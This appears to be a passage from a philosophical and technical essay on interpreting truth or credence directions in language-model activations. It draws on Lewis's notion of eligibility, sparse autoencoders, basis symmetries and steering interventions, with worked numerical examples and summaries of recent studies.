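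The dispute about what Lewis believed is still open. Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, points out that Lewis concedes in both papers that it would be better to start with attitudes than with language. He also mentions a 1993 footnote that counts against his own reading, in which Lewis says that some things are by their nature more eligible than others to be referents. The choice of reading matters for probes because on Williams's reading we compare the lengths of definitions, while on Weatherson's we ask what it would be reasonable to believe given the subject's evidence.

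### Ranking the rivals of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein's rivals to truth include being true and easily verified, being believed by most Westerners, and being true at some other possible world w, where a possible world is a complete way that things might have been. The first two can pass a test of negation only on suitable questions. If neither a statement nor its negation is easy to verify, a probe for "true and easily verified" should score both near zero and fail the consistency test. A probe for what most Westerners believe should fail in the same way on questions where most of them have no opinion. Truth at w has no such gaps. It passes every test of coherence, as does each row of truth values for "cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain", so a ranking by naturalness would be most useful here.

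We can rank the four by counting the basic terms, including "and", in the shortest definition of each. The ranking depends on which terms we take as basic. Vocabulary 1 contains "true", "easily verified", "believed by", "most" and "Westerners", along with ordinary words for describing how a world differs from ours. Vocabulary 2 replaces "true" with "holds at" and has a name for every world, including ours. Vocabulary 3 has two words: "settled", for what is true and easily verified, and "received", for what most Westerners believe.

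| Property of a statement | Vocabulary 1 | Vocabulary 2 | Vocabulary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 2 | No definition |
| True and easily verified | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Believed by most Westerners | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| True at w | Length depends on w | 2 | No definition |

In the first vocabulary, truth is the most eligible candidate, and truth at w becomes less eligible the more w differs from our world. In the second, truth is truth at one of the named worlds, so it is as eligible as truth at any other named world. In the third, truth is the least eligible because it can't be defined from "settled" and "received". Two situations could agree about everything settled and received and still differ about an obscure fact.

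Lewis would reject all three vocabularies and measure the length of definitions written in terms of the perfectly natural properties. But no one can write out such definitions, and we have no agreed way to compare their lengths. In a letter that Schwarz quotes, Lewis accepted the idea of using definitions as the measure but said he had no "theory of simplicity of definitions" to offer. His own account of language makes it even harder to compare "true sentence" with "believed by most Westerners". A sentence is true if what it means is the case, and on his account its meaning depends on conventions, which consist partly of beliefs. Definitions of both phrases in terms of physics would therefore have to define belief. They would have most of their length in common, and it isn't obvious which would be longer.

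Williams's argument about numbers also has a counterpart here. For a set of 500 contrast pairs, we can specify any labelling by listing the 500 statements it counts as true, which takes 499 uses of "or". A definition of truth in terms of physics would surely be longer, so the list seems more eligible by Lewis's measure. But the list fails on fit, because it implies nothing sensible about statements outside the set. If the network treats new true statements as it treated the old ones, truth describes the network better.

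We get a firmer result by assigning contents to particular states instead of to the direction as a whole. Suppose the sentence "Paris is in France" scores 0.9. The state might then represent that Paris is in France, that Paris is in France and this is easy to verify, or that most Westerners believe Paris is in France. The second and third contents each contain the first as a part, so they take longer to state in any vocabulary that has no single word for the whole. This seems the best argument that eligibility favours truth, though it gives only a presumption, which evidence about the network could overturn. If a direction gave high scores to popular misconceptions and low scores to surprising facts, we should say that it tracks common belief, however long the definition.

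Weatherson's reading could reverse the order. On that reading, we apply charity by considering what would be reasonable for a subject with this history, and a language model's history consists largely of text that people have written. Text is more direct evidence of what its writers believe than of how things are. If a thousand statements confidently say that a remedy works, it may be safer to conclude that people believe in the remedy than that it works. A reasonable subject would often draw both conclusions, but if it drew only one, it would be the one about what people believe.

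Naturalness doesn't help us choose between another pair of rival contents, what this model believes and what a character it is simulating believes. Both have the form "believed by so-and-so", and changing the name doesn't make the definition longer.

### Contents and vehicles

A content is what a state represents, for example that Paris is in France. A vehicle is the internal state that represents it, such as a pattern of brain activity or the position of an activation along a direction. The same content can have different vehicles, just as the same message can be written in ink or chalk. Lewis ranks only contents. He takes the states and their causal roles as given, asks which contents to assign to them, and says that the nature of the states is "beside the point".

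Researchers with a probe approach the problem from the other side. They usually take the content as given, because they assume that the model's sentences have their English meanings, and they look for the vehicle. Eligibility therefore helps them in some situations and not in others:

- One direction might represent either of two contents. For example, it might track truth or common belief, on statements where these coincide. Lewis's ranking applies directly.
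- Two directions might carry the same content, as the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) did in the toy case. The ranking can't choose between them, because there is only one content to rank.
- Two directions might carry different contents, as Schouten and Bloem's directions for pleasantness and (probably) truth did on COPA. Even if truth is the more natural content, a network can represent both, and the ranking doesn't determine which representation guides its answers.

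Extending eligibility to vehicles would require a measure of how natural a direction is, and a reason to think that naturalness makes a direction more likely to be the credence. Lewis ranked contents because he thought that interpretation would have no solution if all contents were equally eligible. That reason doesn't automatically apply to directions, because the states of a network already differ in their causes and effects, and those differences might select one direction without any ranking.

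His views on causation do provide a limited reason. When a hot skillet melts butter, Lewis counts the motion of the skillet's molecules as the cause. He denies that the skillet's having whatever property plays the role of heat is a second cause, because that property is too disjunctive and depends too much on things elsewhere. If beliefs cause behaviour, very unnatural properties can't be beliefs. This might rule out a patchwork vehicle, such as position along one direction for sentences with an even number of words and along another for the rest. It wouldn't obviously favour one ordinary direction over another, since a position along either is a weighted sum of the same activations.

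Williams's derivation suggests a more general reason. If the best theory of a network is the simplest one that fits, it has to specify both the vehicles and their contents, and complexity in either counts against it. Suppose one direction takes 2 steps to describe and tracks what most Westerners believe, which takes 3 terms to define. Another takes 6 steps to describe and tracks truth, which takes 1 term to define. Suppose also that treating either one as the model's credence explains its answers equally well. If steps and terms count equally, the totals are 5 and 7, so the theory that uses the first direction is better, although the second direction has the more natural content. But if a step counts for only a quarter as much as a term, the totals are 3.5 and 2.5, and the theory that uses the second direction is better. Lewis was vague about how to weigh eligibility against fit, and anyone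 who extends his proposal to directions would also need to decide how to weigh simple vehicles against natural contents.

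## Simplicity and prominence inside the network

To extend eligibility from contents to vehicles, we need a way to say that one direction is simpler than another. Researchers already use several such measures, though usually as training settings rather than as claims about belief. The measures can disagree, and most of them depend on the coordinates used to describe the activations.

### Five measures and what they favour

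- Linear readability: a feature is simple if a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers it. This favours what the network has already computed over what a probe would have to compute for itself. Every candidate direction passes, so it can't choose between them.
- Small weights: a direction is simple if a probe with a short w separates the statements, where the length of w is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This favours directions along which the true and false groups lie far apart.
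- Share of variance: a direction is prominent if activations vary a great deal along it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction with the most variance, then the one with the most at right angles to it, and so on. This favours whatever differs most among the statements in the sample.
- Sparsity: a direction is simple if most entries of w are zero. On another version, it is simple if it is a single entry in a dictionary of directions, a few of which are enough to rebuild any given activation.
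- Description length: a direction is simple if we can specify its probe, and correct the probe's mistakes, in few bits.

If activations have 4,096 entries and each probe weight is stored in 8 bits, a probe that uses every entry has a description length of 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits. A probe that uses only three entries takes 60 bits, because each entry takes 12 bits to identify and another 8 for its weight. Listing the answers to 1,000 test statements takes 1,000 bits, so by this measure the larger probe explains nothing, even if it is always right.

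A limit on weights or description length would exclude most arbitrary labellings, but it is harder to tell whether the limit reflects anything about the network.

### Rotating the network

Whether a direction has mostly zero entries depends on the choice of axes, and the network's behaviour doesn't determine one. The residual stream is the vector that the layers revise for each token. Each layer reads from the stream through some weight matrices and adds its results back through others. *QuaRot* (2024), which describes a way to compress models, explains how to rotate all of these vectors without changing any output. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists the changes to the weights:

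1. Apply the rotation Q to the token embeddings and to every matrix that writes to the stream. The stream now holds Qh wherever it held h.
2. Leave the normalisation steps alone. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm now produces a rotated copy of its old result.
3. Apply the reverse rotation to every matrix that reads from the stream. Each reader then receives exactly the numbers it received before.

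Rotating a probe together with the activations leaves its output unchanged. Earlier, "Paris is in France" had the activation (1.5, 0.5) and w was (2, −1), which gave 2.5. A quarter turn changes these to (−0.5, 1.5) and (1, 2), and the product is still −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. An eighth of a turn changes the sparse direction (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), which has no zeros. Rotation preserves lengths, angles and shares of variance, so it undermines only sparsity in the entries of w and any description length that relies on that sparsity.

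The symmetry has limits. Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the entries and so treats the direction (1, 1, ..., 1) differently from all others. In two dimensions, LayerNorm turns (1, 1) into zero, but rotating (1, 1) by an eighth of a turn gives (0, 1.41), which LayerNorm doesn't turn into zero. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, leaving an RMSNorm model that computes the same function. Normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), if we leave distinct gains where they are, the only rotations and reflections still allowed are those that reorder the coordinates or reverse their signs. But when the gains come just before a reading matrix, we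 can merge them into it and recover the full symmetry. The limit is more serious in models that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream, because the gains then come between the writing matrix and the stream, and rotation changes the function.

Training can still favour axes that the function doesn't. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why individual coordinates are special in practice, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation with the finding that a small model trained with ordinary gradient descent had no special axes. In a matrix-fitting experiment, *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the starting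 point changed Adam's final answer by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's by no more than rounding error.

These axes are real features of a trained network, but they seem to contribute little to its performance. *S2D* (2026) cites work in which rotating the axes during training removed the extreme activations that Adam tends to produce, without harming performance. Separately trained copies of a network also don't share axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of the small model Pythia-70m and finds that they differ roughly by a random rotation. A dictionary of features fitted to one copy failed completely on another, but after a single fitted rotation it accounted for 85% to 99% of the variance. If copies that do the same job share the angles between directions but not the axes, a measure of simplicity should ignore the axes.

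### Changing the units

Angles and lengths are less secure than this suggests, because they change when we stretch some coordinates more than others. Suppose that every tested true statement has the activation (3, 1) and every false one has (−3, −1). Many directions separate them. The shortest vector w that makes w·h equal 1 for the true statements and −1 for the false ones is (0.3, 0.1), which relies mostly on the first coordinate.

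Now suppose that, over a large sample of ordinary text, the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1/3. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe, and Farquhar and colleagues did so with the spread in their own datasets. In this example, the division is also a case of whitening, which gives every direction the same variance. It changes which direction is simplest:

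| | Original units | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| False statements | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |
| Shortest w | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) |
| A new statement | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| w·h for the new statement | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Verdict | True | False |

Both probes are right about every tested statement but disagree about the new one. The rule "choose the smallest weights" selected first one probe and then the other, although only the units had changed. Changing the units also changes angles. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles in the original units but about 167° apart after whitening. Share of variance is an even worse criterion, because whitening gives every direction the same share in ordinary text.

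RMSNorm gives some reason to favour the network's original units. It divides by a length, and stretching a coordinate changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, so stretching is not a symmetry of the network as rotation is. The gains weaken this reason because they rescale the coordinates straight after normalisation, and each layer has its own gains, so different layers read the same stream in different units.

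Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a more principled way to measure angles in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). A model computes the logit for each token by taking the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that token. If the activation is (2, 3) and the token's vector is (1, 1), the logit is 5. Doubling the first entry of every activation and halving the first entry of every token vector gives (4, 3) and (0.5, 1), and the logit is still 5. The outputs therefore don't determine ordinary angles at this point in the network. Park and colleagues' causal inner product measures angles so that two concepts are at right angles if they can vary independently, as a word's language (English or French) and gender (male or female) can. They estimate it by whitening the token vectors.

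This replaces an arbitrary choice with a reasoned one, but some arbitrariness remains. The estimate weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including rare word fragments, and other weightings would give different angles. It also relies on the vectors used for output, whereas most probes read middle layers. Finding unrelated concepts at right angles is only weak confirmation, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already close to a right angle, typically with a cosine of about 1/64.

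Another proposal is to choose axes by how much they matter to the network's later computation. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) reports that this method isolated relevant features better than PCA in small networks for arithmetic and image recognition, but brought no substantial improvement in language models. Nobody has yet found a measure of angle that the network itself clearly determines.

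### When the most prominent feature is the wrong one

CCS favors prominent features, although its loss has terms only for consistency and confidence. For example, the two members of each contrast pair might sit at 3 and −3 along one feature's direction, and at 1 and −1 along the direction for truth. Probes of length 1 along either direction are perfectly consistent, but the lower score is sigmoid(−3) = 0.05 for the first feature and sigmoid(−1) = 0.27 for truth, so the losses are 0.002 and 0.072. The truth probe needs a weight vector three times as long to reach the same loss as the other probe.

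Farquhar and colleagues tested what this preference leads to in practice. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means clustering, running each method from 50 random seeds on Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. PCA and k-means work on the difference between the two activations in a pair and ignore consistency.

In the first experiment, the models read film reviews followed by a statement that the review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, all three methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt cut accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the random word instead. Many CCS probes identified the word with 100% accuracy but others did not, although the probes differed only in their starting weights. The design strongly favors the random word,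 because the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, right at the end of that word.

Results on other datasets suggest that prominence determined what the unsupervised methods found. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, the correct answer accounted for more variance than the random word did, and PCA and k-means found the correct answer. On the same task with T5-11B, all the unsupervised methods performed at chance, but a probe trained with labels succeeded, so the information was present but not prominent. The random words had less effect on the instruction-tuned model, though some of its CCS probes still found them.

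The second experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. Alice, a character described in the prompt as an expert, says that the review is positive or negative, again at random. The prompt then ends "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to classify the reviews. One mention of the opinion was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it had to be repeated several times for the instruction-tuned model.

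The probes that appear to track what Alice believes may only detect whether the two sentiment words in the prompt ("positive" or "negative") are the same. Farquhar and colleagues warn in a footnote that this simpler feature fits equally well. If Alice says "positive", the matching text is the one that ends in "positive", so a probe for matching words gives the same answer as Alice. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can miss the right answer, but not that they find the beliefs of simulated characters.

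A third experiment made the opinion implicit. The prompt shows Alice classifying texts by topic and explains that she avoids the answer "company" because she dislikes capitalism, but it doesn't include her answer for the final text. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did fairly well on other topics. Word matching can't easily explain this, so it is better evidence that a probe can track what a character would say. But PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, and the instruction-tuned model was accurate on both kinds of text.

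Farquhar and colleagues also tried natural changes of wording on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Chinchilla's probes did poorly with a plain prompt, but improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid popular myths, whether or not it attributed these instructions to a "Professor Smith". The other two models showed less systematic differences. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would not depend on such instructions. That seems hasty, because the instructions could change what the model computes about an answer, not only which feature the method selects.

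Finally, CCS and PCA gave the same answers more often than independent methods with their accuracies would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Agreement above this baseline is weak evidence by itself, since two good methods may fail on the same hard questions. But it fits the calculation above. At a fixed length of w, a consistent CCS probe lowers its loss by moving the members of each pair apart, and the top principal component is the direction along which their differences vary most.

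### Are learned features the network's own divisions?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) might offer a better standard of naturalness, since it looks for the features from which a network builds its activations. It learns a dictionary of thousands of directions and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them, using no negative amounts. This kind of sparsity is less sensitive to coordinates than small weights are. If three entries rebuild an activation exactly, then after any rotation or stretching the same three entries, transformed in the same way, still rebuild it. (In practice SAEs settle for an approximate fit, and the measure of error depends on the units.)

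If every good dictionary had a feature for truth, that would be a strong reason to regard truth as one of the network's natural divisions. But the dictionaries would first have to contain the same features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that if two runs find different features, they can't both have recovered the true ones.

Early results on whether sparse autoencoders learn the same features each time were discouraging. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed between training runs and counted a feature as shared if its match in the other run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia-160M. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a feature can be interpretable without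 being reproducible.

The size of the dictionary also affects the features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, and describe the square with a single entry. The larger dictionary gives the sparser description, but its entries are not the basic features. In GPT-2, they found an entry for "Einstein" that they could break down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They concluded that the choice of dictionary size is subjective.

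The evidence from 2026 is more favourable. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were mostly rare and related to spelling or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, they spanned much the same region of activation space in every run, as if each run had divided one region differently. When the researchers repeated this on a randomly initialised network, most of the stable features disappeared, though an automatic system still produced plausible explanations for what remained.

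Some of the instability comes from the SAE itself. An SAE makes a quick estimate of how much of each entry to use. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead calculated this separately for every activation. On four small vision and language models, their directions agreed across seeds 17.6% better than the average of six existing methods, but only 1.9% better than the best of them. They acknowledge that agreement between runs doesn't prove that either run has found the true features, because runs of the same method can share a bias.

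Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best case that natural units exist. They assume that a network builds every activation from at most K of its M basic features, and that these features are distinct enough and occur in varied enough combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe the activations exactly while using fewer features at a time. Any dictionary with fewer than M features must sometimes use at least 2K of them at a time. Suppose someone usually sees trees beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they also need a word for "no sidewalk", so they would have done better with "tree" and "sidewalk".

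The theorem doesn't show that real networks satisfy its assumptions, but it has testable consequences. Common features should persist as dictionaries grow. Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also overlap. Those tested shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, whereas the sets of directions found by PCA never shared more than 15% and usually shared almost none. Because PCA's results depend so heavily on which texts the researcher chooses, this is a strong argument against treating share of variance as a mark of naturalness.

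Peng and colleagues also respond to Leask and colleagues. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as dictionaries grew, then returned in the largest ones. This dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more entries at once, which suggests that compounds like "blue square" may result from requiring too much sparsity. However, they studied embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for comparison with other texts. They have not yet tested the theory on the residual stream, where most searches for credence take place.

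None of these studies reports a stable feature that behaves like a credence, and SAEs are not well suited to finding one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* notes that most SAEs allow only positive amounts of each feature, so a direction with a meaningful opposite needs two features. A network's confidence that a statement is true and its confidence that it is false would then be separate features. A statement with credence 0.5 might activate neither, just like a shopping list, which can't be true or false.

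### What training favours

The best argument for simplicity is that training favours storing useful features prominently. If the network stores truth at 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, later layers can read it with weights a third as large. Gradient descent usually starts from small weights, and training often penalises large ones, so it should tend to reach solutions that need only small weights first. On this view, simplicity is more than the researcher's preference, because the network is unlikely to rely on a direction that takes enormous weights to read. The finding that stable SAE features matter most for GPT-2's predictions is consistent with this argument.

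But the features useful to a language model are those that help it predict text. The most recent word helps a great deal, which may be why "banana" was so prominent. Topic, style and grammar also help, and may be more prominent than truth. Some prominent variation doesn't affect the next word at all. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that on constrained prompts the final prediction draws on fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands. Prominence is therefore reasonable evidence that a feature acquired some use in training, but poor evidence that its use is to represent what is true.

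The argument also suggests a better measure of simplicity, based on the weights of the network's own later layers rather than a probe's. In the two-dimensional example, suppose a later layer reads the stream with the weights (0, 2). It receives 2 from the true statements at (3, 1) and −2 from the false ones at (−3, −1). After whitening, the layer needs the weights (0, 2/3) to compute the same function, and it still receives 2/3 × 3 = 2 and 2/3 × (−3) = −2. It receives −2 from the disputed statement in either set of units, so it groups that statement with the false ones, whichever probe has the smaller weights.

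## Causal role: which direction the model uses

Beliefs guide action, so the most direct way to choose among candidate directions is to find out which one guides the model's behavior. Causal role also avoids the main difficulty with simplicity, which is that the size of the weights a probe needs depends partly on the units the researcher chose. Whether a given change to an activation alters the output depends only on the network.

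### Information and use

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat information and causal efficacy as separate conditions on representation. On Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that p if p is certain given that state. Looser definitions only require the state to make p more likely. A successful probe is good evidence of information in the looser sense. One example is a probe on the activations of Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

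A model's activations can carry information that the model doesn't use, just as the colour of a car's exhaust carries information about engine wear but doesn't affect how the engine runs. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding therefore proposed three criteria for saying that a probe has found a representation. As Herrmann and Levinstein summarise them, the activations must carry information about the property, the model must use the activations in the right way to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein think the third criterion adds nothing for belief, since any state that marks statements as true could mark false ones.

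Their own use condition requires that the model tend to use the representation "in a role appropriate for belief" when it determines its output. Affecting the output isn't enough, because goals and suppositions affect it too. As Chalmers points out, a system that represents a proposition might believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A model that believes the train is late might tell a passenger not to hurry, one that wants the train to be late might try to delay it, and one that supposes the train is late might work out what would follow.

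Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If we move its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of a direction, and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses that direction. In their other example, moving the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" in the same way makes the model recommend a $75 record player as cheaper than a $50 one.

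### An intervention step by step

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, carried out the best-known intervention of this kind, on the Llama 2 models of that year. It had four steps:

1. Find the place. They gave the model a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", followed by "This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the true statement about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop, moved the answer towards "TRUE".
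2. Find a direction there, most simply the difference of means between true and false statements.
3. Shift the activation. They added the direction to the activations of false statements, and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled it so that, by the probe's own reading, the shift turned the average false statement into the average true one.
4. Measure the output. They recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", and divided the change by the normal gap between true and false statements.

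Suppose the difference in probability averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the shift raises the average for false statements to 0.59. The effect is (0.59 + 0.6) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the shift didn't change the difference, and an effect of 1 means it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones.

Marks and Tegmark found directions using statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. In the last row, the direction comes from text with likely and unlikely endings:

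| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first three probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but shifting activations along their directions had very different effects in the smaller model, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model uses its direction. A direction can also change a model's answers about truth without being a good measure of truth. The probe for likely text (last row) generally classifies true and false statements badly, yet shifting activations along its direction still changed many answers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and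 probability were closely correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), but they leave the question open.

Average effects can also hide failures on individual samples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt for constructing steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Vectors from all seven types had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied greatly across samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

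Researchers can also remove a direction instead of shifting along it. If d is a direction of length 1, they replace the activation h with h − (d·h)d, which leaves nothing along d. For h = (1.5, 0.5) and d = (0.6, 0.8), d·h is 1.3, so the new activation is (0.72, −0.54). Yu, Bulusu and colleagues used both operations in *From Directions to Cones* (2025). They trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions so that adding one to the activation for a false statement made the model answer "Yes", and removing it from the activation for a true statement made it answer "No". They then tested random mixtures of the directions in each set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mixtures changed the answer every time, even with five directions. In Gemma-2-9B, they did so at least 97% of the time, but in Gemma-2-2B the rate fell from 100% with two directions to 27% with five.

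This experiment could have found directions for the word "Yes". Such a direction would also produce "Yes" when added and might well produce "No" when removed. Removing a credence direction should instead leave the model undecided, since the model would have lost its only information about whether the statement is true. Yu and colleagues also trained the directions to leave unrelated answers unchanged, which rules out some crude ways of forcing a "Yes" but doesn't show whether the directions represent belief or only assent.

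### Effects beyond "true" and "false"

More recent models also respond to the basic intervention. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that shifting activations along difference-of-means directions reversed "True" and "False" labels in almost all cases, except in Qwen. But a belief should influence much more than these labels. Someone who says a bridge is closed when asked a true/false question, but drives towards it anyway, hardly believes that it is closed.

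*Truth-value judgment in language models* tests whether moving a premise along a truth direction also moves a related hypothesis later in the text. The results suggest that it does, and that the direction is one of the causes through which the model takes the premise into account. There is no obvious reason why a direction for the word "TRUE" would have this effect. But the effect is internal, so it is evidence that the model uses the direction to assess other statements, not that it acts on the result.

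In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B along a direction that separated true from false statements in every domain they tested. This slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers. Steering along directions that worked only in particular domains generally increased that preference. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may play no part in making the model's output truthful.

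That would count heavily against the general direction, but there is another explanation. Adding the same vector to every statement should raise the model's credence in all of them, true or false. If a traveller becomes more confident both that the train leaves at nine and that it leaves at ten, we have no reason to expect a better choice between them. So adding a genuine credence direction need not make a model more truthful. We should instead test the direction by adding it to one statement and subtracting it from a competing one, then checking whether the model favours the first. Intervening at a single layer could also miss the place where the network uses truth directions, since Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that these directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for reasoning.

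Training can also change what a model asserts, but the model's choices may not always change with its assertions. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) tests models trained on false facts. Asked to reply in one factual sentence, two of these models asserted the false answer 11 times out of 12. In a separate task, models chose a card from a board on which one card matched the false fact. A version of Gemma trained on the false facts chose that card on 26 of 300 boards, compared with 8 of 300 for a version trained on true ones. For Llama, the counts were 3 and 2.

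Even the increase in Gemma may have little to do with the false fact. The matching card made up a similar share of wrong choices in that model (26 of 95, or 27%) and in the other version (8 of 32, or 25%), so the training seems to have made Gemma worse at the task in general. If a probe direction rated the false fact as true in such a model, and the rating affected only what the model asserted, the direction would meet Harding's use criterion for the task of answering questions but not Herrmann and Levinstein's condition for belief.

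### Reading and writing

A probe reads an activation h by computing w·h. An intervention writes to it by replacing h with h + a·d, where the number a sets the strength. The vectors w and d are different mathematical objects, although researchers often call both "the truth direction". If a change of units doubles one entry of every activation, the same entry of d doubles but that entry of w halves.

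The two can differ even in fixed units. Suppose a network stores truth along (1, 0) and some other feature, such as how formal a statement is, along (1, 1). A statement with truth value t and formality f has the activation

h = t(1, 0) + f(1, 1) = (t + f, f).

Writing along d = (1, 0) changes only truth. To read truth, we need w = (1, −1), since w·h = (t + f) − f = t. For example, the statement with t = 1 and f = 2 has the activation (3, 2), and w gives 3 − 2 = 1. Reading with (1, 0) would give 3, of which 2 is formality. Each step of writing along (1, −1) would raise truth by 2 but also lower formality by 1, since (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1).

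According to Marks and Tegmark, logistic regression can classify well and steer badly because it is fitted to find a good boundary, which tilts its direction to cancel other features. The difference of means doesn't have this tilt. To classify new statements from the same dataset, they multiplied the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary within the true and the false groups. This produces a tilted vector for classification, and the original difference of means can still be used for steering.

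If both w and d are correct, w measures a quantity and d changes it, as a thermometer measures a room's temperature and a heater changes it. It is therefore a mistake to ask which of them is the model's credence. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark test whether d is good at changing the quantity. The candidate directions in the search for credence are meant to measure it, and a poor result with h + a·w doesn't show that the network doesn't use w·h.

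### Directions that act alike

An intervention can show that a direction matters, but many other vectors may have the same effect. Suppose that activations have three entries, and that the later layers turn a small change in the activation into changes in the logits for "TRUE" and "FALSE" by multiplying it by this matrix:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in "TRUE" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
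| Change in "FALSE" | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The vector d = (1, 0, 0) raises "TRUE" by 1 and lowers "FALSE" by 1. The vector v = (−1, 0, 1) changes neither, because its first and last entries cancel. So d + v = (0, 0, 1) has the same effect as d, though the two are at right angles. Adding any multiple of v or of (0, 1, 0) to d also leaves its effect unchanged.

These vectors are interchangeable for writing but not for reading. For the activation h = (2, 0, −1), d·h is 2 and (d + v)·h is −1, so the two vectors would give opposite verdicts as probes. The network's answer depends on the sum of the first and third entries, which is 1 here and favours "TRUE". Its reading vector for this answer is therefore (1, 0, 1), and we can find it by changing each entry in turn and recording the effect on "TRUE". In this simple network, interventions uniquely determine the reading vector but not the writing vector.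 A real network is more complicated because its response to a change in one entry can depend on the prompt and on the other entries.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of the result about writing. They assume that the later layers are smooth enough to approximate by a matrix (the Jacobian) near a given activation, that the prompts are varied enough to distinguish different values of the trait, and that at least some changes to the activation affect the output. If a nonzero vector v has no effect under this approximation, adding any multiple of v to a steering vector leaves its effect unchanged, so behaviour can't identify a unique steering vector.

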